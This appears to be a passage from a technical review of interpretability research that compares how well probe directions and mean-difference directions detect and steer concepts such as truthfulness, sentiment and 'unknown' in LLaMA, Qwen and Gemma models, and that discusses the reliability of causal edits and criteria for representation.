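In one test, the model answered "True" to 710 of 800 statements before the edit. Removing the features that ranked high on both lists changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only four the other way, and factual accuracy fell from 40 to 33 per cent. The edit therefore made the model less likely to answer "True" rather than more honest. The number of changed answers also depends on how close each answer was to the threshold, as with the output margins of models that always answer YES, so two models could rely equally on a truth direction and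 still have different rates of changed answers.

### The best probe and the best push in three models

Sadeghi and Becker (2026) asked in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* whether the direction that best detects a concept also best changes the model's behaviour. They ran the same tests on three instruction-tuned models from different families, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B.

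A probe's weights may not be the best direction for steering a model, even when the probe is perfectly accurate. Suppose the first entry of a hidden state is t + n, where t is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and n is unrelated variation. The second entry is n. A probe with weights (1, −1) recovers t exactly. True and false statements differ on average only in the first entry, so the mean difference is (2, 0). If the model's answer depends on the first entry, a push of length 1 along the mean difference moves that entry by 1. A push of the same length along the probe's weights moves it by only 0.71 and also changes the second entry, which may affect something else. If the answer depended on the difference between the two entries, the probe's weights would steer better, so finding the better direction for a real model takes an experiment.

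Sadeghi and Becker tested a series of directions between these two kinds:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Δμ is the mean difference, Σ is the covariance within the true and false groups, and I is the identity matrix. With a small λ, the direction avoids unrelated variation, as the probe does in the example, and as λ grows, it approaches the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker scored each direction as a probe by its AUROC on held-out texts. To compare the pushes fairly, they set each push's strength so that it changed a model's next-token predictions on 200 neutral sentences by the same small amount, measured by KL divergence.

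For both truthfulness and sentiment, the best probe was not the best direction for steering in any of the three models, and steering always worked better closer to the mean difference. The same pattern appeared in 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and layer. In Gemma, the mean difference was almost useless as a truth probe (AUROC 0.596) but was one of the better directions for steering.

The steering gap between the best probe and the mean difference varied by concept. For truthfulness, a direction near the best probe had 21 to 64 per cent of the mean difference's effect. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and directions between the two did 27 to 56 per cent better. But most of that gain disappeared when the probe and the steering used the same texts, so it may be due more to the prompts than to how the models represent sentiment.

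In the truthfulness comparison between models, a steering effect is the change in the log odds of the correct answer against the most likely wrong one, so an effect of 0.33 multiplies the odds by about 1.4 and an effect of 0.60 by about 1.8. The effects near the best probe were calculated from the published ratios.

| Measure | LLaMA | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe, AUROC | 0.960 | 0.961 | 0.968 |
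| Effect of the mean difference | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Effect of a direction near the best probe | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Effect of the mean difference, simpler prompt | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.19 |

The probes are almost equally accurate, but the effects of the interventions differ. Part of the gap comes from smaller pushes in LLaMA. The permitted side effect was the same for all directions within a model, but it was 0.0013 for LLaMA and 0.0020 for Qwen and Gemma. For small pushes, the effect grows roughly with the square root of the side effect, so LLaMA's 0.33 would rise to about 0.41 with the others' limit, still well below 0.60.

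The order of the models also changes with the direction and the prompt. Qwen comes first for the mean difference and Gemma for the direction near the best probe. The last row comes from a test in which Sadeghi and Becker dropped an instruction to answer literally and only when certain. Gemma then fell to last place, although it had the largest permitted side effect in that test. These steering effects can't rank the models by how much they use truth in general.

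Steering depends more on the choice of layer than probing does. In LLaMA, the effect of steering with the mean difference was 0.455 at layer 10 of 32, 0.333 at layer 14 and 0.011 at layer 28, while the best probe at each of these layers had an AUROC between 0.93 and 0.97. Sadeghi and Becker chose layer 14 in advance for their main results. This puts LLaMA at a disadvantage, because the effects in Qwen and Gemma were largest at the layers used for those models.

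The last concept was "unknown", meaning that a model gave no correct answer to a factual question in six attempts. Here the probe and steering rankings differ more clearly. The probe's AUROC was 0.915 for LLaMA, 0.933 for Gemma and 0.945 for Qwen. But on questions that each model had answered wrongly and with little consistency, steering towards "unknown" raised the share it declined to answer by 44 percentage points for LLaMA, 30 for Qwen and 18 for Gemma. LLaMA had the lowest probe score but the largest steering effect, even with the smallest permitted side effect. The comparison isn't quite even, because the labels and the sets of wrong answers came from each model's own responses.

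Random pushes raised these figures by only 1 to 9 points. Steering had little effect on wrong answers that a model repeated consistently (2 to 5 points). Even when one of the other attempts had been correct, steering rarely produced a correct answer, and random pushes produced one about as often. Steering along this direction therefore changes whether a model answers, but there is no sign that it retrieves facts the model had failed to express.

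### Carrying a direction into another model

Sadeghi and Becker also took directions from one model and used them in another. Using only neutral text, they fitted one linear map from model A's hidden states to model B's, and another from B's to A's. A push is a movement in A's space, so they applied the A-to-B map to it. A probe scores A's hidden states, so using it in B requires mapping B's hidden states into A's space and scoring them there. This is equivalent to multiplying the probe's weights by the transpose of the B-to-A map.

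For truthfulness and sentiment, the transferred probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. The transferred mean differences kept 44 to 93 per cent of the steering effect of the target's own mean differences. In 11 of 12 cases, this was a smaller share than the probes kept. For "unknown", the probes kept 89 to 96 per cent of the AUROC and the mean differences kept 30 to 79 per cent of the steering effect.

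Probes and mean differences need different maps to transfer between models. Truth probes sent through the forward map into Gemma, as if they were steering directions, kept only 10 per cent of their above-chance score. When Sadeghi and Becker transferred Gemma's mean difference for truth through the reverse map, as if it were a probe, it did not steer LLaMA or Qwen towards true answers. The best candidate for detecting a concept in another model is therefore a probe transferred through the reverse map, and the best candidate for changing that model's output is a mean difference sent through the forward map.

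The advantage of probes is less certain than it seems from the result of 11 out of 12. Those cases come from only three models, and the study's own criteria left nine of them unclassified. AUROC is also insensitive to losses near its maximum. The transferred probes kept only 65 to 79 per cent of the distance between the two groups of scores, and by that measure they did better than steering in 9 of 12 cases. The maps also fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts less well than neutral text, so part of the loss in steering may come from the maps rather than from a difference between the models.

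A transferred direction can also be effective without resembling the target model's own direction. Two sentiment directions transferred into Gemma had cosine similarities of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's mean difference, but they had about 70 per cent of its effect.

### What an edit can get wrong

An edit is informative about a property only if it changes that property and leaves others unchanged. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measure both conditions with new probes trained on separate data. Completeness is how fully the edit changes these probes' predictions of the target property. Selectivity, which has a different meaning here than it does for control tasks, is how little the edit changes their predictions of other properties. Overall reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, so an edit with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity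 of 0.5 has a reliability of 0.64.

Researchers tested several kinds of edit on BERT, using sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door", where the verb has to agree with "boy", not "keys". None was reliable at every layer. Edits that switched between singular and plural were far more reliable than edits that removed the information, and more reliable edits had larger effects on BERT's choice of verb. A small effect after removal, as in amnesic probing, may therefore mean that the edit failed. But the fresh probes used to score an edit's completeness can also miss information, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the model can no longer read the property.

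An edit may also remove too much because the probe itself puts some weight on features other than the concept. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar and colleagues, 2022) shows that this happens even in a setting designed to favour the probe, and that removing the probe's direction then damages those features too. Canby and colleagues reply that such criticism is based on experiments with linear removal, and that the most serious problems mostly don't affect edits that replace one value of the concept with another.

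Elazar and colleagues checked for this kind of damage by giving BERT the removed labels back as extra input and retraining its output layer. For coarse parts of speech, word prediction accuracy recovered fully, from 61.9 to 97.3 per cent. For grammatical relations, it recovered only to 73.8 per cent, so the removal must have taken out other information.

More flexible edits can make an intervention test uninformative. In one common test of whether a network carries out a certain algorithm, researchers look for a map between the network's hidden states and the algorithm's variables. They then change a variable through the map and check whether the network's output changes as it would in the algorithm. The map is normally linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any function, then under reasonable assumptions any network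 can be mapped to any algorithm, so passing the test is no evidence that the network carries out the algorithm.

Suppose every input gives a different hidden state. A flexible enough map could identify the input, run the algorithm itself, and then pick the hidden state of another input for which the network already gives the required output. This is the causal version of a probe that learns the task from its labels. Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal tests need an assumption about how models encode information, and that without the linear restriction, researchers have no principled way to trade a map's accuracy against its complexity. A linear edit avoids this problem, but it can miss a property that a model uses in non-linear form.

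### When decodable information counts as a representation

Harding (2023), in *Operationalizing Representation in Natural Language Processing*, combines probes and edits in three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property:

- **Information.** The pattern carries information about the property.
- **Use.** The system uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation.** The pattern could, in principle, represent the property wrongly.

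A probe provides evidence for the first criterion and an edit for the second. The Othello edits also illustrate the third, because they gave the network a board that its moves had not produced, and its next moves fit that board.

Philosophers disagree about whether Harding's third criterion, misrepresentation, is necessary. Harding includes it so that representation can explain a system's successes and misrepresentation can explain its failures. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that neither explains anything by itself, and leaves the criterion out. Herrmann and Levinstein consider it redundant for their account of belief, whose standards of accuracy and use roughly match Harding's other two criteria.

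The use criterion is relative to a task, so a model could represent phrase boundaries for one task and not for another. *Representation in large language models* counts this as a drawback in a general theory, but it suits comparisons between models, which also have to specify a task. The criteria don't rank models, though. If models A and B both satisfied all three, the difference between their probe accuracies of 0.90 and 0.80 would still measure only how well a probe reads the information in each.

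### What a causal comparison would have to hold equal

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, come close to a fair causal comparison of two models. They computed the average difference between text and image vectors in Chameleon-7B, a model trained on both. Removing that direction while the model followed navigation instructions on a grid described in words lowered its accuracy by 27.2 points. Removing the same direction from LLaMA-7B, a matched model trained only on text, lowered accuracy by 2.0 points. The task, the direction and the model size were the same, so the difference is good evidence that Chameleon relies on the direction more.

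Zhang and colleagues also tested models with other designs, but they warn against ranking the models by the size of the effect. They had to construct the direction differently for different designs, and they removed between half and all of it, at layers ranging from the start of the network to near the end.

To compare how much models A and B use truth, a researcher would need to test both on the same statements, limited to facts that both models know, in prompts that suit both. The truth directions would have to be built by the same method, and each model's layer chosen with separate examples, since the layer with the best probe may not be the one where an edit has the most effect. The researcher should check with fresh probes that the edit is equally complete in both models. If it removes 90 per cent of what the probes can read in A and 50 per cent in B, A's answers may change more even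 if both models rely on truth equally. The edit's side effects should also match, both on the task prompts and on neutral text, and random edits of the same size would show how easily any disturbance changes each model's answers.

The effects also need a common scale. Suppose the margin between "true" and "false" is normally 4 higher for true statements than for false ones in A, but only 1 higher in B. An edit that shifts both margins by 0.5 covers an eighth of the normal difference in A and half of it in B. Marks and Tegmark divide each effect by the model's normal difference, so 1 means the edit gives false statements the margin that true ones normally have.
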